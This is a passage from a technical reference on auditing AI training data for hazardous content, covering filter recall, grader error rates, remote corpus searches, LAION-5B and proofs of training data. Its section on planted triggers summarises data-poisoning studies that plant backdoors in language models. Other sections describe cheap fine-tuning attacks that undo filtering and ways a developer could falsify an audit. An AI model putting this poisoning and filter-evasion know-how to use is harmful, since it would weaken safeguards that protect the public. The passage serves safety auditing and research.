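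The auditor also has to measure the grader's specificity precisely. If specificity were 99.8 percent instead of 99.9, the grader would produce 60 false flags instead of 30. To measure specificity with a standard error as small as the leak rate, the auditor would need about ten million harmless documents graded by hand.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) worked through a survey in which 5.3 percent of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for misclassification lowered the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

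Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to AI graders and show that it remains unbiased when the graded documents differ from the calibration documents, provided that the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition and found that it can fail badly. One AI grader's J (Se + Sp − 1, the denominator of the formula) was 0.38 on one model's biology answers but only 0.09 on another's. The smaller J is, the more the formula magnifies any calibration error. An auditor who calibrated a grader on synthetic documents like Anthropic's and then used it on web pages would run the same risk.

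Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem, making a corpus look cleaner than it is. If a grader catches only half of hazardous documents, the upper bound on their share of the corpus, given a sample with no flags, is twice what the rule of three gives. With 3,000 draws, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

### Expert review of flagged documents

Experts can read all 30 flagged documents to find the false flags, which statistical correction cannot identify. A fast grader screens the whole sample, and experts judge only what it flags. Reading all 30,000 documents at one minute each would take 500 hours, whereas spending half an hour on each flagged document would take about 15 hours.

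Expert review does not remove every error. If experts wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the harmless documents they read, they would confirm 0.3 of the 30 on average, as many as the real leaks expected in the sample. Someone who doesn't know the earlier verdicts should therefore reread each confirmed leak. Expert review also can't recover hazardous documents that the fast grader passed. The auditor can estimate how many the grader misses by mixing known hazardous documents into the sample. The auditor can also send the experts some unflagged documents, so that they don't assume everything they receive is suspicious.

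Anthropic has used a similar arrangement for conversations with its Claude models. It worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to build a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. On hundreds of synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning ones and wrongly flagged none. In real use, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. Reviewing flagged conversations in groups then showed that these were harmless.

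The perfect specificity on the test is limited evidence that the filter rarely flags benign text. The overall accuracy of 96.2 percent implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were benign. If the test had 400 prompts, about 100 were benign, and zero errors among 100 is consistent with a false-flag rate of up to 3 percent.

### Publishing the criteria

Publishing the criteria lets outsiders see what a developer's claim covers. A chemist could notice if the rules omitted nerve agents, and a later reader could tell whether the developer had narrowed the rules between models. Under ICAEW's guidance, the intended users of an audit report must have access to the criteria. Private criteria, such as those in a contract, limit who can use the report. A public claim about safety is meant for everyone, which is a reason to publish its criteria.

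However, detailed criteria can themselves be dangerous, because a precise list of the facts that matter for a weapon would help someone decide what to look for. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and journals. The group copied published methods and began growing the bacteria, though it never carried out an anthrax attack. The NNSA shared its list of nuclear risk indicators with Anthropic at a classification level that the company's team could access, and the two tested the classifier on synthetic prompts to avoid exposing classified material or users' conversations.

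O'Brien and colleagues largely avoided this conflict by filtering for proxy knowledge, which isn't unsafe in itself, so they could be fairly open about their data and results. Proxy criteria also match more documents, so an audit needs fewer samples. But a filter might remove nearly all the proxy text and still miss the few most dangerous documents.

When the criteria name actual weapons information, it is more practical to publish only part of them. The developer could publish the general definition, the unit of judgment, the rule for settling disagreements and the grader's measured error rates. It would keep the detailed indicators in a confidential annex and publish only a salted hash of the annex before the draw. RAND's framework uses an independent review body to oversee decisions about disclosure, and a similar body could check that the annex covers everything the public definition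 promises. The public would still have to trust the reviewers' judgment that the annex was broad enough.

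## How much leaked text matters: experiments with imperfect filters

Even with clear criteria and careful graders, an audit only estimates or bounds the number of leaked documents. For example, if a sample of 3,000 documents from the Deep Ignorance kept set contains no leaks, the upper bound for the whole set is about 375,000. Whether that is few enough depends on how much a model learns from the text a filter misses, which sampling can't measure.

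Several research groups have trained models on data that still contained some unwanted text, or measured how much text it takes to undo a filter's effect. None set a pass mark for an audit. The conversions below into model sizes, document counts and recall are this reference's own and assume 1,220 tokens per document, the average in Deep Ignorance.

### Filters with deliberately wrong labels

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, two researchers tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models without harming other knowledge. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge because small models learn too little about weapons to measure. They used a classifier to find medical text in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest.

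The researchers expressed the result as a compute slowdown, which is the computation the filtered model used divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 when they removed individual tokens and about 30 when they removed whole documents.

Larger models in these experiments were also trained on proportionally more text, so training computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 21 million.

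To see how much labelling errors matter, the researchers flipped a random share of the classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones went out. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the share of flipped labels is r, then

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

Their best classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so flipping 10 percent of its labels raised the error rate from 11 to about 19 percent. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each error rate and found that the slowdown fell as a power law as the error rate rose. This means that going from 11 to 22 percent error divides the slowdown by the same factor as going from 22 to 44 percent, so the first few points of error reduce the slowdown the most.

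An auditor can't use this curve to determine how much recall a filter needs. The lowest error rate tested was 11 percent, but the Deep Ignorance blocklist missed only about 2 percent of hazardous papers, and extending the curve that far would be a guess. The error rate also counts harmless tokens that the filter wrongly removed, which are not leaks.

The same researchers found that a developer can compensate for an imperfect classifier by removing more text. They lowered the classifier's threshold so that it removed a larger share of all tokens, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the remaining text. At large enough scale, the aggressive filters came closer to producing a model that knows little medicine and much else. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the harmless text, and a large model can learn what it needs from the harmless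 text that is left. However, aggressive filtering also made the models perform somewhat worse on everything.

They conclude that bad classifiers can make good filters, but they base this on moving the threshold of their best classifier. A classifier that fails to recognize one kind of hazardous text might still miss it at a much lower threshold. Still, the result suggests that an auditor shouldn't treat low precision as a sign of a poor filter, since a developer may have accepted it to raise recall.

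### Filters that miss a known share

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied a filter's recall directly in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. They had machine-translated the Spanish versions, so they knew which texts were in Spanish and could hide a chosen percentage of them from the filter, making its recall 100 minus that percentage.

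The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a little Spanish text, and a filter with 99 percent recall did visibly worse than a perfect one. In this corpus, the missing 1 percent was about 7 million tokens.

Their alternative is knowledge localization. During training, text labelled as Spanish updates only a small reserved group of the model's parameters, and the developer sets those parameters to zero after training. Spanish text that the labels miss can still update the whole model, but it mostly changes the reserved parameters, because they have already specialized in Spanish. Zeroing the reserved parameters also removes much of what the model learned from the missed text.

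When 20 percent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. This share shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In a later experiment on Wikipedia, localization slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 percent. A developer that used localization could tolerate more leaks than one that only filtered, but an auditor would also need evidence that the developer had used it.

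Shilov and colleagues also argue that larger models will need more accurate filters to get the same protection. They base this on research into poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to give a model a hidden behavior.

### Whether planted triggers are a guide to knowledge

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish into the training data. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

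If hazardous knowledge worked the same way, the tolerable number of leaks would stay fixed as corpora grew, and the tolerable share would shrink toward zero. Part of the reasoning carries over to hazardous knowledge. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution, and other research finds a similar effect without triggers. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues inserted new tasks into pretraining data at controlled frequencies and trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex. In small models, updates from common tasks overwrite what the model learned from one rare example before the next arrives.

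The figure of 250 documents is much harder to apply to leaked papers. All 250 taught the same association, whereas leaked papers might each teach something different. The models also only had to produce gibberish, which takes no understanding. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviors need more data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behavior using about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. The behavior took hold far more often in a model with 4 billion parameters than in one with 600 million.

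Diluting planted examples with clean ones can weaken even simple triggers. In fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 1,500 planted examples still worked when mixed with up to 400,000 clean ones, but with only 500, adding clean examples weakened the effect.

Research on facts hasn't produced a fixed threshold either. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats a model's recall of a fact as a curve that depends on how often the fact has appeared in its training data so far, partly because a model can answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a billion-parameter model learned and forgot, and found that frequency alone did not explain the pattern.

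For images, the share of unwanted data mattered more than the number of unwanted images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image-generating model on datasets with different mixes and tested it mostly with prompts designed to elicit unsafe pictures.

| Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
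| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

The same 96,000 unsafe images did more harm in the smaller collection, while the two collections with a 1.2 percent share gave statistically indistinguishable results. Every model had the same size and number of training steps, so the experiment can't show whether larger models learn more from the same share. The 16.6 percent in the first row also shows that an image model can produce unsafe output without any unsafe training images, probably by combining harmless elements. Language models can also combine information from harmless documents, so even a filter that catches every unsafe document might not be enough.

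The filtering experiments test the argument of Shilov and colleagues more directly, and for models up to 1.8 billion parameters their results are evidence against it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the larger models were trained on more text, so a filter with the same error rate would have let through more medical text in total. If a constant amount were enough to teach medicine, the slowdown from filtering should have shrunk as models grew, but it increased. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors, and responding to a trigger is a very narrow behavior.

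But the slowdown is measured against an unfiltered model of the same size. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly, so a large enough one could still become dangerous. The researchers warn that very capable models might learn from the few samples a filter misses, and they call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters.

How audits scale depends on a disputed question, whether the effect of leaked text depends on the number of leaked documents or on their share of the corpus. If the share matters, a sample of a given size is as informative for a corpus of a trillion documents as for one of a billion. If the number matters, the sample has to grow in proportion to the corpus.

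### Undoing a filter by fine-tuning

Researchers can also start with a filtered model and measure how much unwanted text restores the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered Deep Ignorance models on the scientific papers associated with WMDP-Bio, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens, and tested them on WMDP-Bio questions. The models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either. The filtered models could still answer biothreat questions when the prompt included the relevant abstract, so filtering gives little protection against someone who already has the text.

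Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported a much smaller number in *DETER*. They removed the documents most related to medicine from FineWeb-Edu, up to 20 percent of its tokens, and pretrained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. An attacker needed only 100,000 tokens from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to make the filtered model match an unfiltered one. That is less text than a long novel. Their method, which periodically trains the model to predict medical text worse during pretraining, raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens.

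The two attacks differ in size by a factor of about 3,000. Model size explains at most part of that gap, because the Deep Ignorance attack was still over 100 times larger relative to the amount of pretraining data. Medicine is also a broader subject than biothreat knowledge, and a filter for it probably leaves more related text for an attacker to build on. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that worked fastest for the attacker, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used one fixed setting.

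The biggest difference is probably how success was measured. Glarou and Jaggi counted the attack as successful when the filtered model predicted unseen PubMed text as well as the unfiltered one did. A model can improve on that measure by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers without learning much medicine. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so its score on research papers may have been easy to match. Their results on medical questions support this. The model trained with their method eventually matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text, but it did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, even after a much longer attack.

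Shilov and colleagues also measured text prediction, but on text from the same source as the text they had removed. They filtered biology articles out of Wikipedia and trained a model with 254 million parameters. Restoring its ability to predict biology articles took 85 million tokens of biology text, more than half as much as the filter had removed.

Even 305 million tokens is cheap to train on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack on a Deep Ignorance model would cost about 50 dollars in computing, if the attacker had a suitable dataset and the skill to use it. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Restoring the lost ability cost more for larger models, but only about 80 dollars for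 the largest, which had 3 billion parameters. This limits what an audit of an open-weight model can achieve, because a very low leak rate mainly protects against people who lack the data or skill for fine-tuning.

### Tolerable leak counts

The table applies each result to the Deep Ignorance kept set as if it carried over unchanged. The recall figures are based on an estimate, from automatic labels, that the filter removed about 3.9 million hazardous documents.

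| Result | Tolerable leaks it would imply | Filter recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 planted documents were enough for a trigger | Fewer than 250 documents | 99.994% |
| 100,000 tokens undid filtering in *DETER* | Fewer than about 80 documents | 99.998% |
| Deep Ignorance resisted 305 million tokens | Up to about 250,000 documents | 94% |
| Flipped labels | None can be derived | None can be derived |
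| Missed Spanish text | None can be derived | None can be derived |
| Unsafe images | None can be derived | None can be derived |

An auditor could rule out 250,000 leaks with about 4,500 clean draws, which would take one person two weeks to read. Ruling out 250 would take 4.5 million draws and about 37 working years of reading. Whether an audit by random sampling is practical therefore depends on the choice of experiment.

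None of the three counts is a sound pass mark. The trigger result comes from repeating one simple association. Both fine-tuning results concern concentrated text that a model reads after pretraining, while leaked documents are scattered through the pretraining corpus, and nobody has established how to convert between the two. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models may learn better from text during pretraining than afterwards, which would make leaks worse than the fine-tuning figures suggest. The *DETER* result hints at the opposite, because the filtered model had probably read more medical text than the attacker supplied and still lagged behind. Its filter would have had to leave fewer than one medical token in 200,000 to let through less than the attacker's 100,000 tokens, which is implausible for a filter that ranks whole documents.

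The experiments with flipped labels and missed Spanish text both show that a filter's effectiveness drops fastest when it first begins to miss things, but neither identifies a level below which a leak is harmless. The image experiment doesn't identify one either, since unsafe outputs rose steadily with the share of unsafe images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how much data a model needs to learn a dangerous capability as an unsolved question.

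Deep Ignorance could provide a first measurement, because its filter was imperfect and the resulting models are public. The filtered models scored no better than chance on WMDP-Bio questions that they had to answer without seeing the answer choices, so whatever leaked through was tolerable for a model of that size on that test. Researchers could reconstruct the set of documents that passed the filter and grade a random sample. If three of 3,000 sampled documents were hazardous, the best estimate would be that about 375,000 hazardous documents had leaked through without raising the models' scores above chance.

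## Searching a corpus for named hazards: the EleutherAI and OpenMined trial

If as few as 250 leaked documents were too many, an auditor would have to read about 4.5 million random documents to rule out that many. An auditor who knows what to look for can have a computer search the whole corpus instead. The closest thing so far to an outside hazard audit of a private training set used this method, but on a small, specially assembled dataset. EleutherAI held the data, and an outside evaluator searched it for three organisms without being able to read it.

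EleutherAI partnered with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for studying data whose owner will not share it. Bejan and Huebner (2024) described the trial in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*. The post is undated, but EleutherAI's blog index lists it under October 31, 2024, and the repository for the trial's code, OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), dates from the same day.

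### How the trial worked

EleutherAI acted as the developer. Its dataset of more than 200,000 documents combined web pages, a public collection of instructions and answers, and a private set from the UK's AI Security Institute that had a lot of text about the three organisms. The organisms, relatively benign stand-ins for dangerous pathogens, were the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless in most adults.

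OpenMined's software, PySyft, used two servers to keep the evaluator away from the real data. The evaluator tested a search program on a server that held only mock data, invented records with the same structure as the real ones. The evaluator then submitted the code to EleutherAI, which reviewed it and ran it on a second server that held the real documents and was closed to outsiders. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

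The program scored documents by TF-IDF, a standard search method that counts how often a term occurs in a document and gives more weight to terms that are rare in the collection. It flagged roughly 60 documents.

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |
| "influenza" | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |

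The three shares add up to around 140 documents rather than 60, perhaps because the two virus searches returned many of the same pages. Bejan and Huebner think "subtilis" did best because people write it in fewer ways. Many of the documents the program missed were product and reagent pages.

The trial was meant to determine whether the data mentioned each organism, and modest recall can be enough for that if misses are independent. A search that catches each influenza document with probability 0.57 would then miss all of five such documents only about 1.5 percent of the time. In this trial the misses were not independent, and the search could easily have found nothing in a corpus whose only influenza documents were product listings. Checking a claim about a filter's recall also requires a count of the documents the filter missed, which this search could not have given.

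### Why the trial could measure recall

Bejan and Huebner could calculate recall because they knew which documents in the dataset were hazardous. In a real audit nobody has that list, and reading the 60 flagged documents would give only precision. An auditor would have to plant known documents to measure recall this way.

The recall figures also rest on very few documents. By this reference's calculation from the table, the dataset held about 20 documents on *B. subtilis*, 11 on RSV and 22 on influenza. If the program found 6 of 10 RSV documents, the exact 95 percent interval for its recall runs from 26 to 88 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence that the procedure works but weak evidence about how well keyword searches find hazards. Bejan and Huebner, who were mainly testing the procedure, concluded that evaluators should measure a search's performance themselves before running it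 remotely, because performance is hard to measure on data they cannot see.

### Did the query run on the promised data?

The evaluator had to trust EleutherAI at every step. A dishonest developer could read the submitted code, delete the documents it would match, run it on the rest, and edit the summary. OpenMined's copy of the post, *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, lists as future work giving evaluators confidence that the evaluation ran as specified and on the promised data.

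A Merkle root would be part of the answer if the developer published it before seeing the query, because the query reveals what the auditor is looking for. But the root would not show that the program had read every committed document or that the summary was accurate.

The auditor could try to check this by having the developer commit to the program's score for every document, then opening some at random and recomputing their scores. This would catch widespread falsification but would probably miss a few targeted changes. If the program flagged only 60 of 200,000 documents and the developer falsified just those 60 scores, a check of 1,000 random documents would miss the falsification about 74 percent of the time.

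*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a secure hardware environment that hashes private inputs before a computation starts, then signs a statement linking those hashes to the output. Each party can then confirm that the computation used exactly the data that party had committed to.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) applies a similar idea to an AI auditor that can list, read and search a company's private files. The system hashes each file the auditor reads and aborts the audit if the hash differs from the one logged at the start. The search function is a weak point because it uses a database that the company maintains. If the database omitted a file, the search would miss it and no hash check would fail. An auditor looking for hazards would need to run its own search over every file on the logged list.

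PySyft has since run on secure hardware. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a test of a Gemini model on confidential questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses. The pilot tested a model rather than its training data, but similar hardware could in principle compute a corpus's Merkle root and run the auditor's query in the same pass.

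### The search of LAION-5B

The trial's dataset was about 2,000 times smaller than the Deep Ignorance corpus. The best-documented targeted search at full scale is the Stanford Internet Observatory's 2023 search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. LAION-5B is a public dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the nonprofit that built it, says it has more than 5.85 billion entries, each linking to an image on the web.

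*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) used several methods, mainly PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse images and can match them even after small changes. Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the service handled about five images a second by default. At that speed, checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years.

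Thiel's team therefore started with the entries most likely to be illegal, judging by their keywords and a score for unsafe content that LAION had stored with each one. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity permitted to examine such material, confirmed matches. The team then searched the dataset for images mathematically similar to the confirmed ones, which gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates. It also used a classifier designed to recognize abuse images not yet in any database.

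The search found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. That is about one suspected item in every 1.8 million entries. By the formula for clean samples, a random sample would need about 5.4 million draws to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. To include a validated item with the same probability, it would need about 17 million.

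Random sampling does better when the hazard is more common. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports a search of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The Centre found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected were abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. The last column of the table is this reference's own calculation.

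| Dataset | Items | Hazardous items | Random draws for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 700,000 | 680 | 3,100 |
| EleutherAI trial, RSV | 200,000 | about 11 | 48,000 |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 3,226 | 5.4 million |

### Known and unknown hazards

A targeted search finds only items that resemble hazards the searcher already knows about, so the number it finds is a lower bound. According to IT World Canada, the Stanford report called its count a "significant undercount", partly because databases of known images are incomplete. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times higher. The NudeNet search did not look for abuse images that were new to the charity.

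Dead links also lowered the Stanford count. About 30 percent of the links the team checked no longer worked, so nobody could tell what a model trained earlier had seen there. A commitment to a list of links would have the same weakness because the image behind a link can change or vanish, so the leaves of the tree have to hash the content itself.

Unlike a search, a random sample lets its reader recognize a hazard that nobody thought to look for, but it will almost never contain a one-in-a-million item. Human Rights Watch reported 399 links in LAION-5B that might expose children's private information. The linked images were not abusive, so no database of abuse images would have flagged them. A clean random sample loosely bounds the share of every kind of hazard that its reader can recognize. After 3,000 clean draws, LAION-5B could still contain almost 6 million bad images.

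An auditor can search for the named hazards first, have the developer remove what the search finds, and then sample at random from the rest. The search must come before the final commitment, or the developer will have to publish a new root.

Developers already run targeted searches on private data, but outsiders can't check them. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that in 2025 it had detected 1,098,047 instances of possible child sexual abuse material in public web data and removed them before training. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376, a precision of 0.4 percent. Amazon had scanned billions of items, so it lost very little data to false alarms. These figures don't measure how many abusive images the scan missed.

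### What LAION removed

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and announced a cleaned version the following August (LAION, 2024). It had obtained 16.2 million hashes of known images and links from child-protection organizations and compared them with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against tampering. This let it check entries without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated, and said many of them were probably dead. About 5.5 billion entries remain.

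LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links. But the bound holds only for images already on the lists. Exact hashes also miss a known image that someone has resized or saved again, which PhotoDNA can often recognize. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 hashes Thiel gave LAION matched an entry. If all 3,114 came from images found through the dataset, as seems likely, exact matching missed many of them.

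Anyone with both the original and cleaned versions could compare them and get a list of working links to abuse images, a problem Thiel had raised with Hendrix. To hide the 2,236 links, LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that had a high score for unsafe content and suspicious keywords.

A text developer that published both its unfiltered corpus and its kept set would expose its removed set in the same way.

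### Showing an auditor confidential documents

Thiel's team could search LAION-5B because the dataset was public. Companies keep most text corpora private, and the law does little to make companies disclose them. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, notes that California, like the European Union, requires only summaries. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), owners of AI systems withhold access because they worry about users' privacy, security and intellectual property.

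Copyright lawsuits have led some companies to open their training corpora to inspection. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let representatives of several authors view its training data on a locked-down computer in a secure room at its headquarters. Futurism reported that this was the first time the company had let outsiders see the data. The inspection protocols in other cases are similar. The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) for Microsoft's data specifies a secured laptop with tools for viewing and searching. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) for Anthropic's data specifies a computer with no outside internet access and a directory of the training data.

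In such a room, visitors see whatever the developer has loaded onto the computer. With a published Merkle root, they could check it by hashing every document on the machine and comparing the result with the root.

Protecting trade secrets can conflict with the audit. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a January 2025 order that OpenAI hand over a complete dataset used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, and the plaintiffs argued that these would not reveal every infringement. The judge agreed with them but let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical details sealed. If a developer gave its document count only to the auditor to protect trade secrets, outsiders could not check a random draw.

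A random sample also reveals the mixture of sources, which developers guard. An auditor with 3,000 random documents could estimate the share from any one source to within about 2 percentage points. The auditor would therefore need to sign a confidentiality agreement even if every document were a public web page. Opened documents may also contain personal data or copyrighted text, and a developer facing lawsuits has reason to fear that an auditor's notes will end up in court. A search that returns only totals, as in the EleutherAI trial, exposes much less.

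The drawn documents can be dangerous, and some material is illegal even to view. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers never viewed the abuse images. They sent matches to child-protection organizations, which confirmed them where possible. Similarly, in an audit for weapons information, a government body could read the flagged documents and give the auditor only a count. In the EleutherAI trial, the data holder did this screening itself, which would be a conflict of interest in a real audit.

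Secure rooms and legal agreements work for a lawsuit, but *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* warns that they are hard to scale to routine checks.

### Comparing two private sets

Sometimes the auditor's list of hazards is also secret. A government might want to know whether a developer's corpus contains any of its classified documents, without showing them to the developer or reading the corpus. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a protocol designed for banks with a similar problem. A bank might suspect a company of training a model on stolen customer records, but to prove it, the bank would have to disclose the records, which might itself break European privacy law.

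In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before training. The company publishes a commitment to its training data and, after training, a proof. From these alone, an auditor can check which training records are also in the bank's set, without seeing the contents of any record. The method uses zero-knowledge sets, which let the holder of a committed set prove whether an item is in it while revealing nothing else. The proof also shows that the company carried out each training step correctly on its committed data.

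Sharma tested the protocol on simple statistical models of credit-card defaults, with at most 23 features per customer. The overlap check added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record, regardless of dataset size. At that rate, checking all 375 million documents in the Deep Ignorance kept set would take about 20 days on one machine and produce 7.5 terabytes of proofs, so the overlap check could plausibly scale. Proving the training steps is far harder, since each step took about 3 seconds even for these tiny models. The overlap check also finds only exact matches, so a reworded copy of a classified document would pass, as it would with proofs of absence.

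The protocol also has an unsolved problem. The company commits to its data in two forms, one for the training proof and one for the overlap check, and Sharma assumes that both contain the same records. The protocol doesn't enforce this, so a dishonest company might be able to train on the stolen records and submit a set without them for the overlap check.

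## Proof-of-Training-Data: linking a dataset to a model's weights

Sharma's protocol does not establish whether a company trained on the same records it submitted for comparison, and every audit of a committed corpus has this problem. A Merkle root fixes a set of documents, but the root would be the same if the developer had never trained a model. The developer might have trained on the committed set plus other documents, on only part of the set, or on different text altogether.

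When a developer claims to have filtered hazardous documents out of its training data, the danger is that it also trained on text outside the committed dataset. Putting the removed documents back would undo the filter, whereas skipping half of the clean documents would probably make the model weaker.

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a public trust that would license training data. They said the trust would need to verify that a developer used its dataset, used no other, and deployed the resulting model. To check that a developer used the dataset, they suggested planting secret pairs of inputs and answers in it and testing whether the model had learned them. But a model trained on the dataset and a lot of other text would also pass that test. To rule out other data, they turned to Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method for settling who trained a model.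 The trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and a checker repeats the training between a few of them.

### What a proof would have to do

Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made the first direct attempt to close the gap. They defined Proof-of-Training-Data as any protocol by which a developer convinces an auditor which data produced a given set of weights. The developer trains on an ordered dataset and hands over the weights, the dataset, the settings and some evidence about the run. A valid protocol must meet two conditions:

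- If the developer reports the true dataset, the auditor accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the developer reports any other dataset, with any false evidence it could feasibly compute, the auditor rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. The second condition is very strict, because a dataset that differs by one document counts as a different dataset.

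No practical method meets this requirement. The auditor could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The repeated run would also end in slightly different weights, because computers round the result of each addition and different processors add numbers in different orders. Choi and colleagues write that any check using less computation is nearly certain to miss a change of a few data points. They therefore concentrated on false reports that misstate a substantial share of the data, and describe their methods as heuristics rather than a provably correct protocol.

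The evidence is the series of checkpoints, which developers usually save anyway. The checkpoints, data and settings make up the training transcript.

### A seed made from the dataset

A training run begins from random weights and reads the data in a random order. If the developer could choose both freely, it might work backward from a finished model to a false transcript that seemed to lead there from a clean dataset. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the random seed from the data:

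s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks to allow several experiments on the same data. Public formulas turn s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. The auditor repeats the calculation and checks that the transcript matches.

Changing a single document reshuffles the whole dataset. In the four-document toy tree, let the root serve as the seed. The 24 possible orders are numbered in ascending order from 0 (1234) to 23 (4321), and the remainder when the root is divided by 24 selects one. The root 23 gives the order 4, 3, 2, 1. If the developer changes the third document from 340 to 341, the root becomes 209, the remainder is 17, and the order is 3, 4, 2, 1. With 375 million documents, two unrelated orders would agree on only one position on average.

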